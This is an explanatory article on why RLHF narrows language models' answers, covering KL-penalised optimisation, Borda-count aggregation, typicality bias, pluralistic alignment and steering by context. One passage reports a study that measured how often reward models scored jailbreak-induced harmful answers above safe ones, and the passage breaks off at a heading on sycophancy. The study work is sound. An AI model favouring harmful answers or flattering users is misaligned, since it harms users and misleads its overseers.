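# The limits of RLHF, and whether steering by context could replace preference-based fine-tuning

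## What do RLHF and steering by context each change in a language model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers to the same request and choose the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict those choices, and training then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The method took its standard form in 2022 and did much to turn text predictors into chat assistants.

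Critics of RLHF say that training a model towards a single score narrows it, so that it keeps giving the same few answers from the same point of view. Some propose steering by context instead, which means directing the model through its input, with instructions, examples, role descriptions or labels for the desired quality of text. RLHF changes a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its response to every input, whereas steering by context changes only the input.

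### What a base model does with a prompt

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) given the text so far, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. A base model has been trained only on this prediction task. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates the result with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The base version of Llama 3.1 continues it with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. The output of Tülu 3, a fine-tuned model from the same family, gives Bush's name and his dates in office, then ends.

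Another prompt might be a request for advice: "My mother is 84 and can't manage on her own any more. What should I do?" For a base model, this is the opening of some document, perhaps a newspaper column, a scene in a novel, or a forum post, in which case more of the post may follow. Among the continuations that give advice, some recommend that the mother move in with her child, some paid help at home, and some a care home. The model spreads its probability over all of these.

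A language model's distribution is usually written p(y | x), the probability of a continuation y given a prompt x. Changing the prompt changes this distribution without changing the model's weights. For example, adding "Reply from a social worker who specialises in older people:" after the forum question makes professional advice more likely and further forum chatter less likely.

The range of outputs a base model can produce is useful, but something has to select among them. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) observes that a model should know about a misconception held by half the population but should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject. Fine-tuning makes the selection once, by changing the model's weights, while a prompt makes it each time the model is used.

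### How preference-based fine-tuning works

Post-training is everything developers do to a base model's weights. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out the recipe that others then copied. The paper started with OpenAI's GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT.

Their recipe starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce chosen example answers. A team of about 40 contractors wrote the answers, and the SFT data covered about 13,000 prompts. For the question about the mother, a contractor might write a reply that asks what she wants and then goes through the help available. Training raises the probability of each token of that reply, given the question and the tokens before it. SFT alone can narrow the range of answers a model gives. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) note in *What Is Lost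 in Post-Training?* that when each request has a single target answer, the loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on that answer. This result assumes an idealised model with no limits on what it can fit, but Ouyang and colleagues did train for 16 passes over their data, even though the model had begun to overfit after one, because the extra passes improved its ratings from people.

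Next comes the reward model, which gives an answer one number. It learns from comparisons because, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine answers to a prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. To turn pairs into scores, developers commonly assume the Bradley-Terry model:

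P(A preferred to B | x) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))]

Here r(x, A) is the reward for answer A to prompt x. Suppose A advises the child to take the mother in and scores 1.5, while B advises a care home and scores 0.5. The formula then predicts that people choose A about 73% of the time. The prediction depends only on the gap between the scores, so scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would give the same result. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

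The reward model's score does not record why people prefer one answer to another. One contractor may prefer A because it is kinder, another because it is better written, and a third because it matches how her own family does things. InstructGPT's contractors also agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out that the Bradley-Terry formula was devised for matching players in games. They say it remains unclear whether the formula suits reward modeling, where people compare so few of the possible answers.

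The last stage is the reinforcement learning itself. The model answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm (PPO, in InstructGPT's case) adjusts the weights to maximise

average r(x, y) − β · KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x))

where π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model, normally the SFT model from which this stage starts. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over the answers that π gives. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they part. The weight β sets the price of parting. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference (some papers, that of Dierking and colleagues included, use the letter for the inverse).

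As an invented example, suppose that A and B, with their rewards of 1.5 and 0.5, are the only possible answers, and that the reference model gives A 30% of the time. Raising A to 60% increases the average reward by 0.3, from 0.8 to 1.1, and produces a divergence of about 0.19. With β at 0.1, the penalty is about 0.02, much smaller than the gain in reward. With β at 2, the penalty is about 0.38, which is larger than the gain.

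Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model producing the kinds of answer on which the reward model is accurate, and it guards against mode collapse, in which the model concentrates probability on a few answers when many would be acceptable. Observers were reporting mode collapse in RLHF models by 2022.

Their own contribution, direct preference optimisation (DPO), reaches the same objective without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. The objective has an exact solution, in which the reference model's probabilities are reweighted by reward, and one can read that solution backwards. If π is the best model for some reward, then the reward of an answer must equal β · log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry uses only differences between rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels.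 What remains is a loss that a developer can minimise directly on pairs, with A the chosen answer and B the rejected one:

loss = −log σ( β · log[π(A | x) / π_ref(A | x)] − β · log[π(B | x) / π_ref(B | x)] )

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Each training step makes A more likely and B less likely, and the step is larger when the model currently ranks the pair the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues tested the method on models of up to 6 billion parameters and found it at least as effective as PPO. Lambert rates it slightly lower, at about 80% or more of the final performance, with far less work. DPO doesn't address the critics' complaint, because it assumes the same single scale of reward and the same pull towards the reference model, and differs only in how it optimizes for them.

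Developers in 2026 add other signals to this recipe. According to Lambert, much of the feedback now comes from AI models, and a growing share of the computation goes to training with rewards that a program can check, such as whether a maths answer is correct or whether code passes its tests. Developers also write specifications of how a model should behave, and Dierking and colleagues say that following one partly involves working out which of its rules applies. A program can't check advice about an ageing mother in this way, so training on such requests still depends on the preferences of people or AI models.

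### The forms of steering by context

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) showed how much GPT-3 could do without any change to its weights. They gave the model an instruction alone (zero-shot), an instruction with one worked example (one-shot), or as many examples as fitted into its context, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot), and the model predicted the text that came next. In *The Prompt Report*, Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues (2024) list the components of such prompts, including instructions, examples and roles. They also warn that the term "in-context learning" can mislead, because the examples may only be specifying a task that the model had already encountered in training.

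| Form | What it could look like for the question about the mother | Training it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Put her independence before her safety." | None, though fine-tuned models follow instructions more reliably |
| Worked examples | Three earlier questions from carers, each with the reply that a helpline gave | None |
| Role description | "You are a district nurse with twenty years of home visits behind you." | None |
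| System prompt | A standing message from the charity that runs the chatbot, placed ahead of every conversation | Once, so that the model can read the conversation format |
| Quality label | "Rated 9 out of 10 by geriatric nurses", placed before the answer | Once, on answers that carry such labels |

A base model can process the wording of a system prompt like any other text. But chat models also use special tokens to mark off the system message, the user's message and the reply, and a base model may have learned nothing about these tokens. When Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) applied a new fine-tuning method to base models in *Spectrum Tuning*, they had to take the numerical representations of such tokens from the fine-tuned versions, because the base versions had no trained ones.

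In label-conditioned training, developers mark each training text with a quality grade and train the model to predict the text given the grade. Afterwards, a user who wants good answers puts the top grade in the prompt. The idea predates prompting in its present form; Schulhoff and colleagues count "control codes", markers that specify what kind of text a model should produce, among the forerunners of the prompt. Someone still has to judge the answers to produce the grades, but the model learns to produce good or bad answers on request, and the training doesn't push it to give the good answer every time.

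Sorensen and colleagues distinguish two uses of context. Context can call up an ability the model already has, as when two or three examples establish that the task is translation. It can also override what the model would otherwise expect, as when examples of one woman's letters should make the model write like her and nobody else. They call a model's ability to respond to the second use in-context steerability, and a model may handle the first use well but the second poorly. Telling a model to answer the question about the mother in clear English calls up an existing ability, while telling it to answer as her devout and rather stubborn family would is a harder test.

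An early comparison between a prompt and the full recipe comes from Ouyang and colleagues. Their contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time. Against a GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt in front of each request, the figure fell to 71%. So the prompt closed part of the gap and left most of it. The prompt came out of a contest in which two of the authors spent an hour each looking for a good one, which is hardly the best that prompting could do. The yardstick also favoured RLHF, since it measured approval by the kind of people whose approval the training had maximised. (Contractors who had supplied no training data showed about the same preference, so the result does not rest on the tastes of a few individuals.)

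### Three things that "range" can mean

The complaint that RLHF narrows a model is really several complaints, and they call for different measurements.

Output diversity is how much a model's answers vary when it gets the same prompt many times, such as the question about the mother. Sorensen and colleagues measure it by drawing 100 answers to a prompt and counting how many are both valid and distinct. A stricter version also requires the right proportions. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) calls a model distributionally pluralistic if it is as likely to give each response as some reference population is. If 40% of adults in a country would take the mother in, about 40% of the model's answers should be to take her in. That suits a simulated opinion survey, but it suits advice much less well, because a worried daughter gets only one answer and doesn't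 benefit from having it drawn at random.

Breadth of viewpoints is about which views the answers cover. The same roadmap calls a model Overton-pluralistic, after the political term for the range of acceptable opinion, if it presents every reasonable answer to a question. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. A single reply can cover all the reasonable answers, for example by giving the case for moving in, for home help and for residential care. Somebody has to decide what counts as reasonable, and a careless decision leads to false balance.

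The roadmap calls the ability to change when asked "steerable pluralism." If a user tells the model that the family puts duty to parents above personal freedom, its advice should follow from that view.

A model can have any one of these without the others. It could return the same balanced survey of options every time, word for word, which is full breadth and no variety. It could also phrase its advice in a hundred ways but always recommend a care home, which is variety without breadth. Dierking and colleagues similarly separate steerability from default behaviour, which is what a model does when the prompt names no perspective. Their example is an assistant that suggests recipes with meat or dairy until it learns that the user is vegan. Such a narrow default is harmless as long as the assistant changes its suggestions once it knows. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026),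 a survey of the field, keeps the roadmap's three categories and adds the question of whether a model should match the judgements of a whole population, a country or a subgroup.

### Two things that "replace" can mean

The claim that context could replace RLHF may mean that developers could drop preference training altogether. They would either give a base model only a well-made prompt, or replace preference comparisons with SFT and labelled data. The prompt or the label would then have to supply everything that preference training does, including an assistant's manners and the refusal of dangerous requests, even when users try to talk the model out of both.

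The other, more modest claim is that developers would still train with preferences but would leave certain decisions out of the weights and settle them in the context. One such decision could be whether to favour the mother's independence or her safety, since families differ over this and the person asking can say which hers favours. Dierking and colleagues write that if a model were perfectly steerable, many alignment problems would reduce to supplying the right context: who the user is and what she prefers, which perspective to represent, and which rule of a specification applies.

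Steering by context requires a model that uses its context well, and post-training may improve or damage that ability. It also requires the user to supply context. A user who types one line about her mother, without naming a perspective, gets the default that somebody built into the weights or wrote into the system prompt.

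## Why does optimising one reward narrow what a model says?

The RLHF objective, reward minus a KL penalty with weight β, has an exact solution, so we can calculate, without training anything, how often the optimal model would give each answer. At the values of β that developers commonly use, that model gives one answer almost every time, even when a large minority of raters preferred another.

### The exact solution

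Take the earlier example again, with rewards of 1.5 for A (take the mother in) and 0.5 for B (a care home), and a reference model that gives A 30% of the time. Finding the best share for A at a given β takes a short derivation, which GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, set out in full. The objective is an average, over the model's own answers, of

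r(x, y) − β · log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Since r is the same as β · log exp(r/β), the reward can go inside the logarithm:

−β · log[ π(y | x) / ( π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) ) ]

The product in the denominator is not a probability distribution, because its values over all answers don't add up to 1. Dividing it by their sum, Z(x), makes it one, and changes the objective only by a constant. What is left is −β times the KL divergence between π and

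π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The objective is therefore highest when π equals π*. The best model's probability for each answer is the reference probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities of all answers add up to 1.

At β = 2, the multipliers for A and B are about 2.1 and 1.3, so A's share rises from 30% to 41%. At β = 0.1, they are about 3.3 million and 148, so A's share rises from 30% to 99.99%.

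Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes Z:

π*(A | x) / π*(B | x) = [π_ref(A | x) / π_ref(B | x)] · exp( [r(x, A) − r(x, B)] / β )

The odds of one answer over another grow exponentially with the gap in their rewards. At β = 0.1, every additional 0.23 of reward multiplies those odds by ten. GX-Chen and colleagues consider a gap of only 0.1 at β = 0.001, a value they describe as commonly used. The better answer is then more than 10^43 times as likely as the other.

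Only the ratio of reward to β matters here. Multiplying a reward model's scores by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten, so a value of β means little unless you know the scale of the rewards.

### From 60% of raters to 98% of answers

In RLHF, the Bradley-Terry model sets the scale of the reward. If 60% of raters prefer A to B, the reward gap that reproduces their choices is log(60/40), or about 0.41. If the reference model gives A and B equally often, the odds of A over B in the best model are 1.5 to the power 1/β. At β = 1 the odds are 1.5, and A gets 60% of the answers, the same as its share among the raters. At β = 0.1 the odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, and A gets 98%.

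Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove the general result for two answers. If a share p of raters prefers an answer, its probability in the optimal model is proportional to π_ref · p^(1/β), under both RLHF and DPO. They say β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises p to a power between 10 and 100. The table applies their formula to answers that start equally likely.

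| Raters who prefer A | A's share at β = 1 | A's share at β = 0.1 | A's share at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | practically 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | practically 100% |

Slocum and colleagues extend the point to wording, arguing that even if people hardly care which of two synonyms a sentence uses, the best model will choose the same one nearly every time. In the table's first row, a 51% preference for one word is enough to cause this at β = 0.01 but not at β = 0.1. If raters are split evenly, training doesn't change the relative probabilities of the two words.

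Even so, the effect on wording is considerable. The advice to take a mother in can be worded in thousands of ways, and the formula applies to each wording separately. If raters slightly prefer some wordings, the best model mostly uses those. It loses breadth of viewpoint because it no longer suggests the care home, and it loses output diversity because it words the remaining advice in the same few ways.

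Some of this sharpening is useful. Slocum and colleagues used a preference dataset in which raters disagreed 37% of the time, and they note that much of the disagreement is probably random error. If 40% of raters misread a question about medication and chose a wrong answer, a model that gives the right answer 98% of the time is better than one that copies the raters. But the reward gap is the same whether the 40% were careless or had different family obligations in mind, so the model's answers are sharpened equally in both cases.

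Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the KL penalty, which is surprising at first because the penalty keeps the model near its varied starting point. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes the pressure to collapse to maximising expected reward, and says the penalty only opposes that pressure. The algebra supports this second explanation. Without a penalty, a model maximises expected reward by giving only the answers with the highest reward, and if a single answer has the highest reward, it gives that one every time.

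What Slocum and colleagues have identified is a reason why the penalty opposes the pressure so weakly. It is the sum of two terms:

−β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · (entropy of π) + β · (average of log π_ref(y | x) over π's answers)

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability, so the first term rewards variety. The other rewards answers that the reference model would also have given. One weight governs both. A developer who lowers β so that training can correct the reference model's faults also lowers the reward for variety, whether she means to or not. (Separating the two weights is one of several remedies that alter the objective.)

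### Answers that earn the same reward

Rewards that a program can check are often 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. All correct answers then have the same multiplier, so the odds between any two of them are the same as in the reference model. If the reference model gives one correct answer nine times as often as another, the split between them is 90/10 whether β is 1 or 0.001.

A reference model might get a maths problem wrong 60% of the time, solve it by algebra 36% of the time and solve it by geometry 4% of the time. With a small β, the best model drops the wrong answers and uses algebra 90% of the time and geometry 10%. Geometry is more common than before, but algebra is still nine times as common as geometry.

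GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure too, because they call a distribution diverse only if every high-reward answer has a high probability. This standard is demanding, since a reference model that gives the algebra answer nine times as often as the other fails it before reward training begins, and training only preserves the imbalance. In the 60/40 example the imbalance is new, because the reference model gave both answers equally often.

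When answers differ in both reward and starting probability, β determines which becomes more likely. GX-Chen and colleagues simulate a case with two good answers. The more common one starts at about 1.7% and has a reward of 0.75, and the rarer one starts at about 0.26% and has a reward of 1. They calculate that the two end up equally likely only when β is about 0.13. In the simulation, the common answer was more likely at β = 0.15 and the rare one at β = 0.10. With many good answers, usually no single value of β makes them all equally likely.

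### Collapse as the correct solution

These results led GX-Chen and colleagues, in a paper at the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, to conclude that mode collapse can occur even when training goes perfectly, with unlimited computation and high-quality data. Under common settings, they found, a perfectly trained model would put most of its probability on a single kind of high-reward answer. People tend to blame mode collapse on training faults such as too little exploration or a poor algorithm. If GX-Chen and colleagues are right, a better optimiser would make it worse, because it would bring the model closer to that solution.

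Their paper also disputes a popular explanation, that the narrowing comes from the direction of the KL divergence. The usual penalty, the reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π_ref), averages over the answers of the model being trained. The forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over the reference model's answers, so it grows very large if the trained model stops giving an answer that the reference model gives. According to the textbook rule, reverse KL makes a model pick one peak of a distribution, while forward KL makes it cover them all. If so, developers could keep variety by switching to the forward KL.

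The textbook rule comes from cases where the model is too simple to fit its target, as when one tries to fit a single bell curve to a distribution with two peaks. GX-Chen and colleagues show that a flexible model can match both peaks under either divergence. What matters is the distribution that the whole objective favours, and with a forward penalty that distribution is

π*(y | x) = β · π_ref(y | x) / [Λ − r(x, y)]

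where Λ is a number, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Answers with equal rewards again keep their reference odds, so turning the penalty round does nothing for the 90/10 split. They also prove that following the gradient of this objective is not the same as minimising a forward KL to any fixed target, so the guarantee of coverage that people associate with forward KL does not carry over.

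When rewards are unequal, though, the two penalties differ more under their formula than their summary suggests. In the 60/40 example, the other penalty gives A about 89% of the answers at β = 0.1, compared with 98% under the usual penalty. At β = 0.01, B keeps about 1% of the answers, compared with practically none under the usual penalty. The majority answer still dominates, but as β falls, the minority answer's share shrinks roughly in proportion to β instead of exponentially. Li and colleagues (2026) provide some experimental support for this milder view in *The Choice of Divergence*. They trained models on maths problems and database queries with penalties of this family, and report that the models kept a broad range of solutions and did better both on a single attempt and when given several.

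In GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, a high β spread probability over more of the good answers but also left more of it on bad ones. The penalty preserves the reference model's occasional nonsense along with the care-home advice.

### Every answer stays possible

Some researchers draw the opposite conclusion from the same formula. As long as β is above zero, the multiplier exp(r/β) is never zero, so any answer the reference model might give remains possible after training. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states this as a formal corollary and concludes that the model "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution". *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* also argues that the penalty avoids collapse, because training with it amounts to updating a prior on evidence.

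The corollary is correct, and it does separate penalised training from training on reward alone, but users benefit only from answers they see. In the 60/40 example at β = 0.1, the care home appears about once in 59 answers. A researcher who draws a few hundred answers will find it, but someone who asks once will probably never learn that the model could have suggested it. With an 80/20 split, it appears about once in a million answers. With a 60/40 split at β = 0.01, it appears about once in 4 × 10^17, which is roughly once in a million years for a service that answers this question a billion times a day.

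So the penalty stops any probability from reaching zero, but it still allows the collapse in variety that critics of RLHF care about. How much variety it protects depends on β and on the size of the reward gaps.

### Raters' liking for familiar text

So far this section has assumed that rewards accurately record what people prefer. In *Verbalized Sampling*, named after the prompting technique it proposes, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that the preferences themselves push models towards the commonplace. Psychologists have found that people like familiar things and judge text that is easy to process to be truer and better. A rater comparing two equally good answers therefore tends to choose the more conventional one. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias.

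They model it by adding a term to the reward:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y | x)

Here r_true is the answer's real quality, and the reference model's log-probability stands in for how typical the text is, because a model trained on a vast amount of writing gives higher probability to conventional text. The weight α measures the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the exact solution gives

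π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Without bias, γ is 1 and equally good answers keep their reference odds, but any positive bias raises γ above 1 and widens the odds between them. If α equals β, for instance, γ is 2, and a 90/10 split between two equally good answers becomes almost 99/1. A request for a joke or a story has many acceptable answers of similar quality, so a slight preference for familiar answers can determine which one the model gives.

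To test for the bias, *Verbalized Sampling* uses HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and checked whether raters found the more typical answer more helpful, meaning the one to which a base model assigned a higher probability. α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. At these values, an answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival would be rated more helpful about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

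The same paper also tested five smaller base models on four other sets of preferences. The models gave a higher probability to the answer that raters preferred in 52% to 62% of pairs. This is weaker evidence because the answers in each pair were not matched for quality, and a good answer may be more probable because it is good. In one of the four sets the rater was GPT-4, so its choices are not direct evidence about human psychology.

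Matching on correctness only partly solves that problem. Two correct answers can differ in clarity, organisation or grammar, and a base model probably assigns higher likelihood to clear, grammatical text. Some of the measured α may therefore reflect a reasonable preference for better writing.

A more serious difficulty is that the size of the effect is unclear, because the HelpSteer estimate uses the average log-probability per token, while the formula for γ uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For answers of 200 tokens, the two differ by a factor of 200. If the α of 0.57 applies to whole answers, γ is about 6.7 at β = 0.1, which turns a 90/10 split into near certainty. If it applies to the per-token average, γ is about 1.03 and the split hardly changes. But for a joke of 20 tokens at β = 0.01, even the per-token reading makes γ about 3.9, and the model almost never tells the less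 typical joke. The data support the direction of the bias much better than any particular strength, which probably varies a good deal with answer length and β.

Collecting more preferences would not remove the bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve it, because an accurate reward model also learns raters' liking for the familiar. The objective contributes to the damage too, since γ is 1 + α/β and a small β therefore magnifies this bias just as it magnifies a majority.

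### What imperfect training adds

Real training does not reach the exact solution, and this shortfall can narrow a model's answers further. GX-Chen and colleagues report an example, though they present it as support for their diagnosis of the objective. They asked Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, for a random number that was either 1 or 2, and gave a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. They repeated the training with several values of β and several random starting points. In all but one of the runs with the ordinary objective, the model ended up giving the same number every time, usually 1, which it had already favoured before training.

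The exact solution does not require this, because both numbers earn the same reward and should have kept their original odds at any β. If the model favoured 1 very heavily to begin with, the runs that ended on 1 might be close to the solution, but then the runs that ended on 2 can't be, because equal rewards never make the rarer answer the more common one. A likely cause is chance. Each training step uses a limited sample of the model's own answers, and if a sample happens to contain more 2s than 1s, training reinforces 2 more often, which makes it more common in the next sample. The penalty should eventually restore the original split, but its effect is very weak when β is small.

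Some developers leave out the penalty when they train on checkable tasks. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, part of a course that accompanies Lambert's textbook, points out that the formula for π* then no longer applies. All correct answers earn the same reward, so a model that always answers 1 scores as well as one that answers 1 and 2 equally often. Which of these models results depends on chance details of training.

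How to keep a model's variety depends on which of these causes is reducing it. Better optimisation would help with the random numbers, at least where there is a penalty. It would not reduce typicality bias, which needs different data or a correction to the reward. It would make the 60/40 problem worse, because a model that still gives B 20% of the time has not finished training and would give B less often if it did.

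Stopping training early can therefore protect a model from narrowing, and developers always stop at some point. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model, on real users' requests with a learned reward model and two standard algorithms. On a test set of creative questions, the average number of distinct kinds of answer stayed at 4.0 with one algorithm and fell from 4.0 to 3.9 with the other, well within the margin of error. A measure of how far the answers differed in meaning fell by about an eighth, while a measure of variety in wording rose. The starting model had already been through post-training, so some narrowing may have happened before the experiment, but the trained model was still far from giving one answer every time.

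## What does a single reward lose when people disagree or judge badly?

The reward model turns many people's judgements into one number per answer before any optimisation starts. In 2022, the AI researcher Tan Zhi-Xuan suggested that this step might help explain mode collapse. An answer can be good as comfort, medical information or a joke, but few answers are good as all three. If raters give only one score for goodness, training keeps the kinds of answer that score well and drops the rest.

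The suggestion treats a base model as a mixture of speakers with different goals. In effect, the model picks a goal that fits the prompt and then words that fit the goal:

P(text | prompt) = the sum, over all goals, of P(goal | prompt) · P(text | goal)

A reply to the question about the mother might come from somebody who wants to console, to inform, or to complain about the price of care homes. Training on a single score moves probability towards the goals that raters like. The model produces less gibberish, but it also loses goals that real people have. Zhi-Xuan expected less collapse if developers collected ratings under several instructions, such as how interesting, how helpful or how accurate an answer is. (This can't explain every case. If a fine-tuned model keeps giving 97 as its random number, it is hard to think of a goal that 97 serves better than 41.)

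*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) develops the idea but describes the ratings differently. It argues that RLHF raters already make "goodness-of-a-kind" judgements, because developers ask them narrow questions, such as how well a response follows the instructions. The ratings are evidence about a standard like helpfulness, and calling them the raters' preferences is misleading. Problems arise when developers use the resulting score outside the setting in which people made their judgements, or where people can't trade one value against another.

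Tan and colleagues accept a single number for narrow choices, such as buying groceries, where people can usually weigh quality against price. But a daughter choosing between her mother's independence and safety may find that neither option is better and that they aren't equal either. A reward model has to rank the two or score them equally, and if the scores are equal, any trivial advantage, such as a slightly cheaper care home, would decide the choice. Tan and colleagues say a good assistant would help her make an informed choice without pretending to know which option is best.

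### How a reward model counts votes

The reward model also combines different people's judgements by a rule that developers did not choose. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) identifies this rule and uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's income, values or mood.

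With hidden context, the learned reward provably ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average share of people who prefer it to each of the other answers. The result follows from how developers fit the Bradley-Terry model. At the best fit, an answer's total predicted wins against all the other answers equal its actual wins. The model always predicts more wins for an answer with a higher reward, so ranking answers by reward also ranks them by actual wins.

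Suppose raters compare three pieces of advice: A, take the mother in; B, pay for help at home; and C, move her to a care home. A 55% majority ranks them A, B, C. The other 45% rank them B, C, A because they think living together would end badly.

| Answer | Share preferring it to each rival | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A, take her in | 55% over B, 55% over C | 1.10 |
| B, help at home | 45% over A, 100% over C | 1.45 |
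| C, care home | 45% over A, 0% over B | 0.45 |

B gets the highest reward, although a majority of people put A first. The fitted reward for B is about 0.53 higher than for A, which implies that 63% of people prefer B to A, when only 45% do. Optimisation then magnifies the gap exponentially. At β = 0.1, a model that was initially equally likely to recommend either would end up recommending B (help at home) about 200 times as often as A (moving in).

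This outcome is defensible, since nobody ranks help at home last and a family meeting might well settle on it. But the result depends on the proof's assumption that raters compare all pairs equally often. If developers leave out the care home, raters compare only moving in and help at home, and moving in wins by 55 to 45. Which of the two the model favours can therefore depend on how often raters saw a third option. In practice a language model writes the answers, so those it gives more often appear in more comparisons.

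Voting theorists have long known that Borda count gives voters a reason to misreport their preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters have the same incentive. In the example, the 55% could claim to prefer the care home to help at home. The totals would then be 1.10 for A, 1.00 for C and 0.90 for B, so their favourite, A, would win. Paid contractors have little reason to do this, but organised users of a public chatbot might.

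Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of the students come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so RLHF teaches the chatbot to mention it less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the information annoys 80% of students by one unit and benefits the other 20% by 20 units. Including it gives an average gain of 3.2 units per student, yet 80% of comparisons favour leaving it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone when there is hidden context, such as the students' family income in this example.

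The learned reward still ranks answers by average benefit if the hidden differences between raters affect all answers in the same random way. Ignoring how strongly raters feel also has an advantage, since catering to whoever holds the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

An experiment in the same paper bears directly on Zhi-Xuan's kinds of goodness. It uses HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which raters judged some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on both together. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

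The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher for 52.4% of the prompts. The one trained on harmlessness did so for only 3.7%, but it picked the more helpful answer to ordinary requests no more often than chance. The combined model scored the harmful answer higher for 25.1% of the prompts, because high helpfulness could offset harm in its single score.

One proposed remedy is a reward model that gives each answer a range of possible scores. A wide range indicates that raters disagreed or applied different standards. When one version of this model ranked answers by the low end of the range, it preferred the harmful answer for 13.4% of the prompts. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary combined model. These figures describe reward models, and a chatbot trained with them might behave differently.

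### When raters form groups

Sometimes the hidden context is the rater's membership in a group with its own tastes. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) prove a lower bound on how much worse a model trained on everyone's ratings serves such a group than a model trained only on that group's ratings. The bound rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the raters falls.

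When groups want opposite things, any single model will disappoint somebody, so "impossibility result" overstates what this proof about RLHF with a single reward establishes. The proof is useful because it shows that the loss falls most heavily on small, unusual groups.

In a simulation, GPT-4 played raters from two groups with different tastes. When the groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When one group outnumbered the other by ten to one, it predicted 72% of the majority's choices but only 42% of the minority's, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

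Chakraborty and colleagues propose training a separate reward model for each group of raters with similar preferences. Their method starts with a guess at the reward models, assigns each rater to the model that best explains that rater's choices, refits each model to its assigned raters, and repeats. In the simulation, it sorted all 60 raters correctly by the fourth round. Once the raters are grouped, the language model trains on the reward of the group it currently serves worst, switching whenever a different group falls behind.

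The new method helped the minority. In one pair of groups, where the majority outnumbered the minority ten to one, a model trained on a single reward beat the starting model in 45% of comparisons judged by the minority's tastes and 55% judged by the majority's. The new method raised these figures to 60% and 57.5%. But a single reward trained on equal numbers from each group reached 52% and 56%, so some of the improvement might come from balancing the raters. The test used only 50 prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge, and the researchers specified how many groups the method should look for.

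The objective also ignores group size, so a group with 1% of the raters counts as much as one with 60%. This protects a religious minority but also a handful of people who want abusive answers. Developers would therefore have to decide which groups to include.

### From a slight bias to sycophancy

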